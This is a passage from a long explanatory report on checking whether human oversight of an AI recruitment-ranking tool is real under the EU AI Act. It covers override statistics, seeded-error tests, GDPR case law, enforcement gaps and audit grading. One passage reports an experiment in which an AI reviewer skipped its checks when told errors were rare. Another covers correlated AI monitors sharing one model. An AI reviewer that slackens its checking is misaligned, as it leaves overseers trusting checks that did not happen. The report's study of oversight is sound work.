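|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings overridden, out of 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Correct rankings overridden, out of 960 | 1 | 33 |
| Override rate | 3.7% | 3.7% |
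| Share of errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Share of correct rankings wrongly overridden | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Wrong results after review | 5 | 69 |

The last row assumes that overriding a wrong ranking corrects it and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. On that assumption, Reviewer B leaves the employer with more wrong results than the 40 it would have had without review, even though the two override rates are identical.

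A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 4% to 2%, the tool may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped paying attention. The agreement rate, which the parole experiment used to measure automation bias, is also ambiguous because it includes agreement with correct advice. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a similar problem in monitoring web pages. Of 298 pages whose content had changed, 294 were still the same length, so checking only the length would have missed nearly every change.

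If the employer knows roughly how often the tool is wrong, a very low override rate can reveal poor oversight. For example, if 4% of rankings are wrong and recruiters override 0.5%, they catch at most one error in eight. A higher override rate does not prove that the oversight is good.

### Better measures

Five other measures are more informative, and the log described earlier already holds most of the fields they need.

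| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | Wrong outputs overridden, divided by all wrong outputs | Someone must know which outputs were wrong |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly overridden | Correct outputs overridden, divided by all correct outputs | The same |
| Time per case | Time from opening to decision | A long time does not prove careful reading |
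| Agreement with a blind reviewer | A second person decides without seeing the output | Both people may be wrong |
| Time taken to stop the system | Time from the first visible sign of a fault to a complete stop | Rehearsals may be faster than real emergencies |

The first two measures belong together, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every error but also reject every correct output. Beck and colleagues call missing an error undercorrection and rejecting a correct output overcorrection. In their experiment, some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work, 66% without). An employer that looked only at accuracy would not notice that its review form discouraged people from reporting errors.

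Time per case is mainly useful for detecting missing reviews. Nobody can read a three-page CV in four seconds, so a log full of four-second decisions is good evidence that no review took place. Longer times are weaker evidence that a review was effective. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and the time they took on the whole task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

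A blind reviewer, who doesn't see the tool's output, helps show what people would have decided without it. Raw agreement between two reviewers can mislead when most applicants fail. If each rejects 90% of applications at random, they will agree on about 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If the two reviewers agree on 91%, kappa is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5, which is moderate at best. Even agreement above chance doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because some cases are hard for everyone and they may make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict.

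The employer could measure how long recruiters take to stop the tool by introducing a fault in a test copy without warning them, such as making the CV reader ignore every second page. Timing should start when the first faulty ranking appears, since recruiters will probably take much longer to notice the fault than to press the button. If they take three days to notice and the tool holds rejections for only two, it will already have sent the first batch. The employer should report the slowest result as well as the average.

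### A seeded-error test

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the most useful of these figures and the hardest to obtain, because in ordinary work nobody knows which rankings are wrong. A seeded-error test solves this by placing known errors among a reviewer's cases.

Suppose the employer prepares 1,500 test applications and gives 60 of them, or 4%, a ranking that is clearly wrong. To establish that these rankings are wrong, two experienced recruiters judge each application independently without seeing a score, and the employer uses only those they agree on. The recruiters under test then work through all 1,500 at their usual pace. At three minutes each, this takes 75 hours in total, which the employer could spread over several weeks.

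The recruiters catch 48 of the 60 seeded errors, or 80%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 68% to 88%. If the employer had set a minimum of 75% beforehand, this result would not show that its recruiters meet it, because their true rate could plausibly be lower. They would have needed to catch 52 errors to show that. The employer would need around 250 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side of 80%.

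The calculation treats the 60 results as independent, but some recruiters are better than others. If two people each saw 30 errors, one might have caught 29 and the other 19. The employer should therefore report results for each person as well as the total, without reading too much into small differences between them.

If the recruiters also wrongly override 5% of the 1,440 correct rankings, they spoil 72 while correcting 48. When errors are rare, even a modest rate of wrong overrides can introduce more errors than the recruiters correct. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, however. Moving a mediocre applicant up the list may lead to an unnecessary interview, whereas leaving a strong applicant at the bottom may deprive that person of a job. The employer should decide in advance how much weight to give each.

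The choice of errors strongly affects the result. In the test by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of the planted misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. The same workers would score about 63% on a test with 20 errors of each type and 82% on one with only misspelt figures. For the ranking tool, the planted errors should match the faults in the software company's risk file, such as CVs with qualifications in tables, and should include subtle cases.

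A result also holds only for the conditions of the test. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If recruiters catch 80% of errors in three minutes, κ is about 1.9 minutes. The two recruiters in the earlier example, who had 59 seconds per application, would then catch only about 41%. Real people do not search this steadily, so the employer should repeat the test at 59 seconds rather than rely on the estimate.

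A catch rate also doesn't apply to applications that nobody opens. If recruiters read a third of the applications and catch 80% of the errors in them, they catch about 27% of all errors, assuming errors are spread evenly. If they always start at the top, they will find almost none of the strong applicants the tool wrongly placed at the bottom. Testers should therefore put some seeded applications at the bottom of the list and count any left unopened as misses.

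### Seeding errors without harming applicants

A deliberate error in live recruitment could deprive a real person of an interview. The safest test runs in a separate copy of the tool, using invented applicants or closed cases with the identifying details removed.

Airports have gone further for years, using a technique called threat image projection. Their X-ray systems insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. When the security officer presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it, so the test does not replace the real check.

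An employer could adapt this by adding invented applicants to its live lists, but it should never alter a real applicant's score. An invented applicant can still take a real one's place on a shortlist of ten, so the tool would have to remove all the invented applicants before the shortlist becomes final and prompt the recruiter to fill the gaps. It would also have to keep them out of the hiring statistics. A small employer without the technical staff to guarantee this should test on a separate copy instead.

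The results are also sensitive personal data about recruiters. If managers use them to punish individuals, recruiters have a reason to look for the seeds instead of the errors. The employer should agree beforehand with workers' representatives on who sees individual scores and what happens after a poor one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Giving recruiters their results privately would do this without turning the test into an appraisal.

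### Reviewers who know about the test

People may check more carefully if they know that someone is testing them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. The officers knew that the system was monitoring their performance, but their scores still predicted how well they did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A test that staff know about can therefore still distinguish better reviewers from worse ones, though it may overstate how well all of them perform on an ordinary day.

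In the same study, about 100 artificial threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers rather than chance. That is enough to divide officers roughly into groups. When a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which by their formula would take about 170 and 390 threats per officer. If recruiters resemble airport officers in this respect, 60 errors shared among several people are too few to decide fairly who loses an oversight role.

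Reviewers can also sometimes recognise artificial cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 34% of the images contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a threat that seemed to float inside the bag. Invented CVs could also be recognisable if one person writes them all in the same style. The employer can check by asking recruiters who are not taking part in the test to pick out the invented CVs. If they do no better than chance, the CVs are probably realistic enough.

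The proportion of errors in the test matters too. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. At the airport they studied, artificial threats appeared in about 3% of bags, far more often than real bombs do. A recruitment test in which a third of the rankings are wrong would keep recruiters unusually alert and make the oversight look more effective than it is, so the example above uses 4%.

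Lijo tested how beliefs about error rates affect checking, using AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer checked business briefs written by another AI, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It missed no errors when told the true rate. When told the rate was 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of all briefs, every time because it had not looked up the relevant line. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that recruiters should hear what they normally hear about the tool's accuracy before the test, so that it reflects their working conditions. That includes any claim by the software company's sales team that the tool is "99% accurate".

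It is sensible to tell staff that seeded errors may appear at any time, without telling them when. The employer can then compare the time staff spend per case in test weeks and other weeks. If recruiters spend three minutes on an application during the test and one minute afterwards, the catch rate from the test is not a reliable measure of how well they catch errors in normal work.

### Real and token review under the GDPR

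Courts have had to distinguish real from token human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and all of them require safeguards. A company can avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, so it may be tempted to add someone who approves the output without reviewing it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 therefore require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

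The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this distinction on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that specialist employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this argument in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' role in the decisions was much more than symbolic. It also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

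The Uber ruling matters for the ranking tool because the existence of a review team did not settle whether people were doing more than approving the output. An employer using the tool would need evidence of what its recruiters examined, what they knew and whether they ever changed the outcome. Training certificates and a staff list would not provide that evidence. Results from a seeded-error test would help considerably, since recruiters who reverse most of the wrong rankings are doing more than approving them. The employer would still have to show that its recruiters reviewed the case in dispute.

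In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated scores for how likely people were to repay, and banks decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself. The Court held that producing the score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection because the work was divided between two companies. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness under the AI Act, cites the judgment as one of two in which the Court linked human intervention to fairness.

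The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. An employer whose recruiters follow nearly every ranking will probably face a similar argument, even if a person makes each final decision. The employer could answer that the rankings are usually right, but it would need measurements to show this, because recruiters might agree with most rankings whether they review applications carefully or not at all. The software company's position may differ from SCHUFA's if it only processes applications on the employer's behalf.

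The employer's legal risk is greatest for the 134,000 applications a year that the two recruiters never open. No person takes part in those rejections, so how well the recruiters review other applications is no defence. The employer would have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and provide the required safeguards. For the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but its draft keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the question of what counts as real review would remain.

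Article 22 of the GDPR also sets a lower standard than the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. Suppose recruiters read every application, understand the tool and sometimes overrule it, but catch only 40% of its errors. A court could reasonably find that their decisions are not solely automated. An authority applying Article 14 of the AI Act could still ask why the software company sold a tool whose errors competent recruiters usually miss.

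## Who checks a self-assessment, and how well such checks have worked

No authority will ask the software company that question before the ranking tool goes on sale, and perhaps none ever will. Much of a self-assessment's value therefore depends on the checks that follow it.

### The argument over self-assessment

In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to require third-party assessment of high-risk AI in general before release. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, made the same request that September.

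Their case starts from a conflict of interest, since the provider decides whether its own product may go on sale. This matters less when the requirements are precise. A manufacturer that measures a charger's voltage can lie about the result, but it cannot easily convince itself that the result is better than it is. Whether people can "effectively" oversee a ranking tool is a matter of judgement, and a company with a launch date will tend to judge in its own favour even if it is honest. Before release, nobody outside the company sees how it reached its conclusion.

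An outside assessor does not remove the conflict entirely. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A notified body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

The Commission defended self-assessment in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal. It argued that internal checks followed by strong enforcement were reasonable at an early stage of regulation, because the sector was innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". The shortage of notified bodies suggests that the Commission was right about the expertise. The Commission also estimated in the memorandum that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500.

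It estimated that human oversight would cost the system's user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The employer in the running example needs 10,000 hours of review a year, which would cost €300,000 even at €30 an hour. The estimate was an average over many uses, and most systems handle fewer cases than this one. But the estimate suggests that lawmakers saw oversight as a small addition to someone's job, and an authority that shares this view will not check staffing very closely.

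### What an authority can demand

The market surveillance authority has much wider access than any customer. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, providers must give it full access to their documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, remotely if appropriate. It can obtain the source code on a reasoned request if it needs the code to assess conformity with Section 2 and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. The provider must also hand over the logs it controls.

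Source code is rarely the most useful evidence about human oversight. The older powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law, are more promising. Article 74 of the AI Act extends them to AI systems and to everyone the Act covers, including deployers. They allow an authority to open an investigation on its own initiative, enter business premises, make unannounced inspections, and obtain a product under a cover identity to test it. An official could buy access to the ranking tool as an ordinary customer and try the override function with several recruiters logged in. The official could also visit the employer's office unannounced, which no notified body has the power to do, and watch two recruiters work through 800 applications.

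An authority that finds a problem has four procedures to choose from:

- **The system presents a risk.** This is the subject of Springlex's *Article 79*. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaches the Act, orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not act, the authority can ban the system in its own country and must inform the others. The ban stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.
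- **The system complies but still presents a risk.** Under Article 82, the authority can require measures even though it has found no breach.
- **The provider wrongly treated the system as exempt.** Under Article 80, the authority can evaluate the classification and require full compliance.
- **The paperwork is wrong.** Article 83 covers a missing CE marking, declaration, registration or technical file. If the provider does not put this right, the authority can take the system off the market.

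Article 82 confirms that an authority can act against a system that presents a risk even when its documentation is in order. Article 83 is the easiest to enforce, because an official can establish from a desk that a declaration of conformity is missing. Showing that recruiters cannot oversee a tool takes weeks and some knowledge of recruitment. An authority with few staff and a duty to report its activity may well come to focus on paperwork.

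Fifteen working days is also a short time to redesign human oversight. If the software company had to add blind review, test it with recruiters and rewrite the instructions, it would probably have to withdraw the tool in the meantime.

### Who can start an investigation

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not require it to give the complainant a decision. Under data protection law, by contrast, a person can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores a complaint for three months.

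Rejected applicants are poorly placed to complain about human oversight because they cannot see it. Staff can see it, as with recruiter R-07, who knows that she had 41 seconds, and her manager, who knows the reason. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection rules to reports of infringements of the Act, so complaints by staff may prove more valuable than complaints by applicants.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the file. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed the procedure, so these bodies must now request information through the market surveillance authority. That authority has to give them access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer. The bodies can get the information in machine-readable form, and they keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company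 directly. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed, Article 77(3) lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

The new route should spare a small equality body from arguing with a software company about trade secrets, but it makes the body dependent on another authority, which is a problem where that authority does not yet exist.

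### When the AI Office is in charge

The AI Office supervises some systems in place of national authorities. The European Parliament and Council gave it exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The exceptions are systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

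The national authority supervises the software company if it built its ranking tool on a model licensed from an unrelated developer. If the model's developer sells its own recruitment agent, the AI Office supervises the developer, but not the employer that uses the agent, unless the two belong to the same group. When recruiters miss the agent's errors, the AI Office would therefore examine whether the design allowed effective oversight, and the employer's national authority would examine whether the employer had assigned enough people to oversee the agent. The two authorities will need to exchange evidence, since each company is likely to blame the other. The amended Act obliges national authorities to help the AI Office. They can also ask the AI Office to act if they suspect an infringement by a company it supervises, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

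The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and the amended Act spells some of them out. It can:

- order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it;
- order a company to retain data and documents;
- enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms;
- appoint independent experts and auditors;
- accept commitments from a company and make them binding;
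- recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules.

The power to order retention matters most for logs, which a company might otherwise lawfully delete after six months. The power to enter premises covers only property in the Union, so the AI Office would have to rely on remote access and documents for a developer in California or Hangzhou. The AI Office's powers to find and penalise an infringement lapse after five years, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous, although the provider must keep its file for ten years.

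The amending regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding is not guaranteed. When the Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit is only one part of the AI Office, and testing whether recruiters can oversee an agent takes different skills from testing a frontier model. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

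### The fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's or deployer's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two figures applies, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps. The ceilings for three invented providers would be:

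| Provider | Breach of a main duty | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million turnover | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Large company, €2 billion turnover | €60 million | €20 million |

Under the rule for small mid-caps, a company's maximum fine can jump when it outgrows the category. If the middle company in the table grows from 749 employees to more than 750 and loses its small mid-cap status, its maximum fine rises from €3.6 million to €15 million.

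An authority can fine a company whose tool nobody can oversee, however good its file is, because the list of punishable breaches includes the provider's duty to meet the requirements of Section 2. An employer that assigns two recruiters where the instructions require six is also liable, for breaching Article 26. The list omits the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping it depends on national law. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, whether or not it is on the list. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which is about €274,000 a day for the large company in the table.

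These fines deter companies only if they expect someone to check. Suppose an authority examines one small provider in a hundred each year and always imposes the maximum fine on those it catches. The small firm in the table would face an expected fine of €6,000 a year, which is within the range the Commission estimated for the cost of verification. Counting only fines, the firm would expect to lose about as much by skipping the assessment as it would save. A forced withdrawal or the loss of customers would hurt the firm much more than the fine, but both also require someone to notice.

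### How many authorities exist

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. Another twelve, including Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland, had appointed one of the two, published a bill or made an announcement, and six had designated none. All 27 had named their fundamental rights authorities, but in at least six countries an equality body that wanted to see a provider's file would have had nowhere to send its request.

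Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

A formal designation may not mean that a supervisor is in place. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine, based on a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The two sources may be referring to different appointments, since a law can appoint an authority for some of the Act's rules and leave the rest for later.

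Member states also organise the work differently. Ireland has given it to 15 existing bodies and Cyprus to a single commissioner. Hungary's market surveillance authority is its Minister for Enterprise Development, which seems hard to reconcile with the requirement that authorities act independently and without bias.

High-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so governments still have a year to prepare. But a new authority will need time to hire people who can understand a test report on human oversight, and the countries that pass their laws last will have the least time to do this.

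### New York City's hiring law

Nobody can yet measure how well the EU's authorities perform, but New York City has regulated automated hiring and promotion tools, which the Act also covers, since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use these tools to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. Because the audit is independent, the law is not a self-assessment scheme. It resembles the Act's scheme in that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and enforcement comes later and mostly follows complaints.

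For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for published audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because an employer whose report was not found might not use such a tool, might have judged that its tool falls outside the law, or might have posted the report where it is hard to find on its website. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one the law does not cover.

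Human oversight was part of the reason, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that claims its recruiters exercise real judgement is outside the law, and nobody checks the claim, so two employers with identical software can have different duties depending on how they describe their recruiters' role.

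The EU has largely closed that gap. The Commission interprets the Act to mean that a human reviewer does not change whether a tool is high-risk, and a provider that relies on an exemption must register the tool. But a company that decides its product is not an AI system, or falls outside Annex III, does not register it. An investigator searching the EU database would not find the product and would be in the same position as the students in New York.

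*Null Compliance* found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the group the tool selected less often still had more than 80% of the other group's selection rate. In American employment practice, a lower ratio is a warning sign. Employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them, since a published audit could help someone sue them. Gerchick (2025) collected all 44 audit reports that could be found by early November 2024 and noted that even some auditors did not consider them complete evaluations of the tools. *Auditing Work* (2024) concluded from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

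The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, then examined the city department that enforces the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered the two years to June 2025. It found the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

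The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and the published summaries. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers in the city. The department had largely not used its formal procedure for such reviews or its access to the city's technology experts.

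The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because a department that does not look for violations will find little evidence of them. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations proactively or to study why so few people complain.

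An EU authority will have stronger tools than New York's department. New York's law reaches only employers, who usually lease the software and cannot see inside it, while the Act reaches the provider and its data. The maximum penalty in New York is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, which a large employer can absorb. But the department's failures had little to do with weak powers. It missed problems in documents that were already public, and the complaints it relied on did not reach it. An EU authority could fail in both ways even with every power in Article 74.

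### CE-marked products and the PIP implants

The CE marking has a much longer record, though an unclear one. In December 2017, when the Commission proposed what became Regulation 2019/1020, it reported that among products authorities had inspected, 32% of the toys, 58% of the electronics, 47% of the construction products and 40% of the personal protective equipment did not meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information.

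Manufacturers of toys and electronics mostly assess their own products, whereas a notified body must assess all but the simplest protective equipment. Protective equipment still failed more often than toys, but inspectors chose the products differently in each sector, so these figures cannot show which kind of assessment works better. The failure rate among all products is presumably lower, because inspectors look for products they already suspect. The failures also include minor faults, such as a missing address on a label, as well as serious ones, such as a choking hazard. Even so, the figures show that the marking alone is poor evidence of compliance.

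Third-party certification has also failed badly. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE marking that depended on approval by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled most of them with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced inspections of the company between 1998 and 2008 but did not examine its business records or test the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

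In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it bought far too little of the approved gel, but no one at TÜV Rheinland had asked for them. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits, whereas Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic ones.

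PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, and most providers of ranking tools will not. An honest provider's file can still mislead an outside assessor in the same way, because the assessor sees what the provider has chosen to document. A notified body could have checked PIP's silicone with a single laboratory test, but to check human oversight it would need a trial with real recruiters. Replacing Annex VI with Annex VII would thus add a second assessor without guaranteeing that the assessor checks the right things. In the PIP case, a public authority found the fault after the harm had occurred, and one would expect the same under the Act's design.

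### What the file is worth in court

A file that no authority reads may still matter in a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, for harm caused by defects.

Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is an Annex III use that the provider assesses itself. Suppose it places a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the list, the dispatcher does not notice, and the man survives with lasting injuries. He has to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, and two sets of rules help him.

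The first concerns disclosure. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. That evidence would normally include the technical documentation, the assessment report and the oversight tests.

The Directive then lets the court presume that the software was defective if:

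- the provider fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm he suffered;
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

Article 14 of the AI Act aims to prevent risks to health, so a breach of it should qualify under the second point. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

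Under the Directive, completing the Annex VI procedure creates no presumption that a product is safe, and a file with an unresolved finding about overlooked calls would be the patient's best evidence. Writing as little as possible, as some lawyers may therefore advise, seems a mistake, because a provider without a test of human oversight has nothing with which to rebut a presumption against it. The provider may also lack the relevant logs, since an injured person generally has three years to sue, and by then the provider may lawfully have deleted the record of what the dispatcher saw.

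The Directive would do almost nothing for the job applicants. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. Its recitals exclude claims based only on pure economic loss, infringements of privacy or discrimination. Those are the harms to expect from most Annex III systems, which are used to decide about jobs, school places, credit and benefits. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

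A rejected applicant can instead sue the employer under equality law. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get. In Galina Meister's case, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU law gives a rejected applicant no right to see the employer's file on whom it hired, although a court may take into account a refusal to disclose anything. She may have a better chance with the help of an equality body, which can obtain the software company's bias tests through the market surveillance authority.

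### Between self-assessment and certification

"Internal" and "third-party" are crude labels. A notified body that the provider chooses and pays is less independent than an inspector whom the state sends, and neither learns much if the provider wrote all the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade audits on three scales from 0 to 3. One is the scale for evidence described earlier, which depends on who could have tampered with it. Another grades whoever controls the auditor:

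| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Nearest equivalent under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people under review | Developers assess their own tool under Annex VI |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Internal assessor from outside the development team |
| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the company under review | Notified body under Annex VII |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Market surveillance authority |

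The remaining scale concerns AI systems that take part in an audit, for example by checking documents or monitoring an agent. If the checker and the system it checks share a model, they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a given fault 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both miss it 18.4% of the time, which is barely better than one check alone. Adding more checkers of the same kind does not help much. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, n checkers are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five checkers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never brings the figure above two. A provider runs this risk if it uses one language model to write its file, power its product and check its compliance.

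The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the software company's internal assessor relies on ordinary unsigned logs, the audit gets a 1. Hiring an outside firm to read the same logs would leave it at 1, so the rule has the practical appeal of directing money to the weakest part of the audit. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP would have scored 2 for control of the auditor but at most 1 for evidence, because PIP supplied it, so a buyer who saw the overall grade would have had some warning.

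Ghanem and Al-Bander also model a weak audit, in which an internal team audits an AI agent using a second, similar agent and the provider's own logs. They calculate that the team would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure depends on assumed values, including the 60% reporting rate mentioned earlier. Regardless of those values, such an audit finds no faults in half of the fault classes they considered.

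The scheme discards information by taking the lowest grade, because an excellent audit with one weak point scores the same as one that is weak throughout. Publishing all three grades would mostly solve this. Higher grades cost more, and a small provider might spend its budget on signed logs when a trial with twelve recruiters would have taught it more. Someone also has to award the grades, and letting providers award their own would recreate the problem of self-assessment. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that an independent audit can still examine the wrong things. A high grade on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance". For example, an inspector with a grade of 3 on every scale could confirm that the override button works and never check how many errors the recruiters catch.

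The amended Act already contains one intermediate arrangement, under which the Commission organises the assessment of a few biometric systems. The notified body has less reason to please the provider, because the provider did not choose it. The same arrangement could in principle cover other kinds of system.

Authorities could also draw Annex VI files at random. If an authority picked 100 providers this way and found serious faults in the oversight files of 20, it could estimate with 95% confidence that between about 13% and 29% of all such files have them. Nobody has ever produced such a figure for New York or the CE marking. Every provider would also know that its file might be checked, which would partly make up for having no assessor before release. EU law requires authorities to choose their checks according to risk, and an official with ten staff will object that random checks spend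 time on companies nobody has complained about. But rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain, so an authority that waits for complaints about human oversight will have almost no information for choosing its cases.
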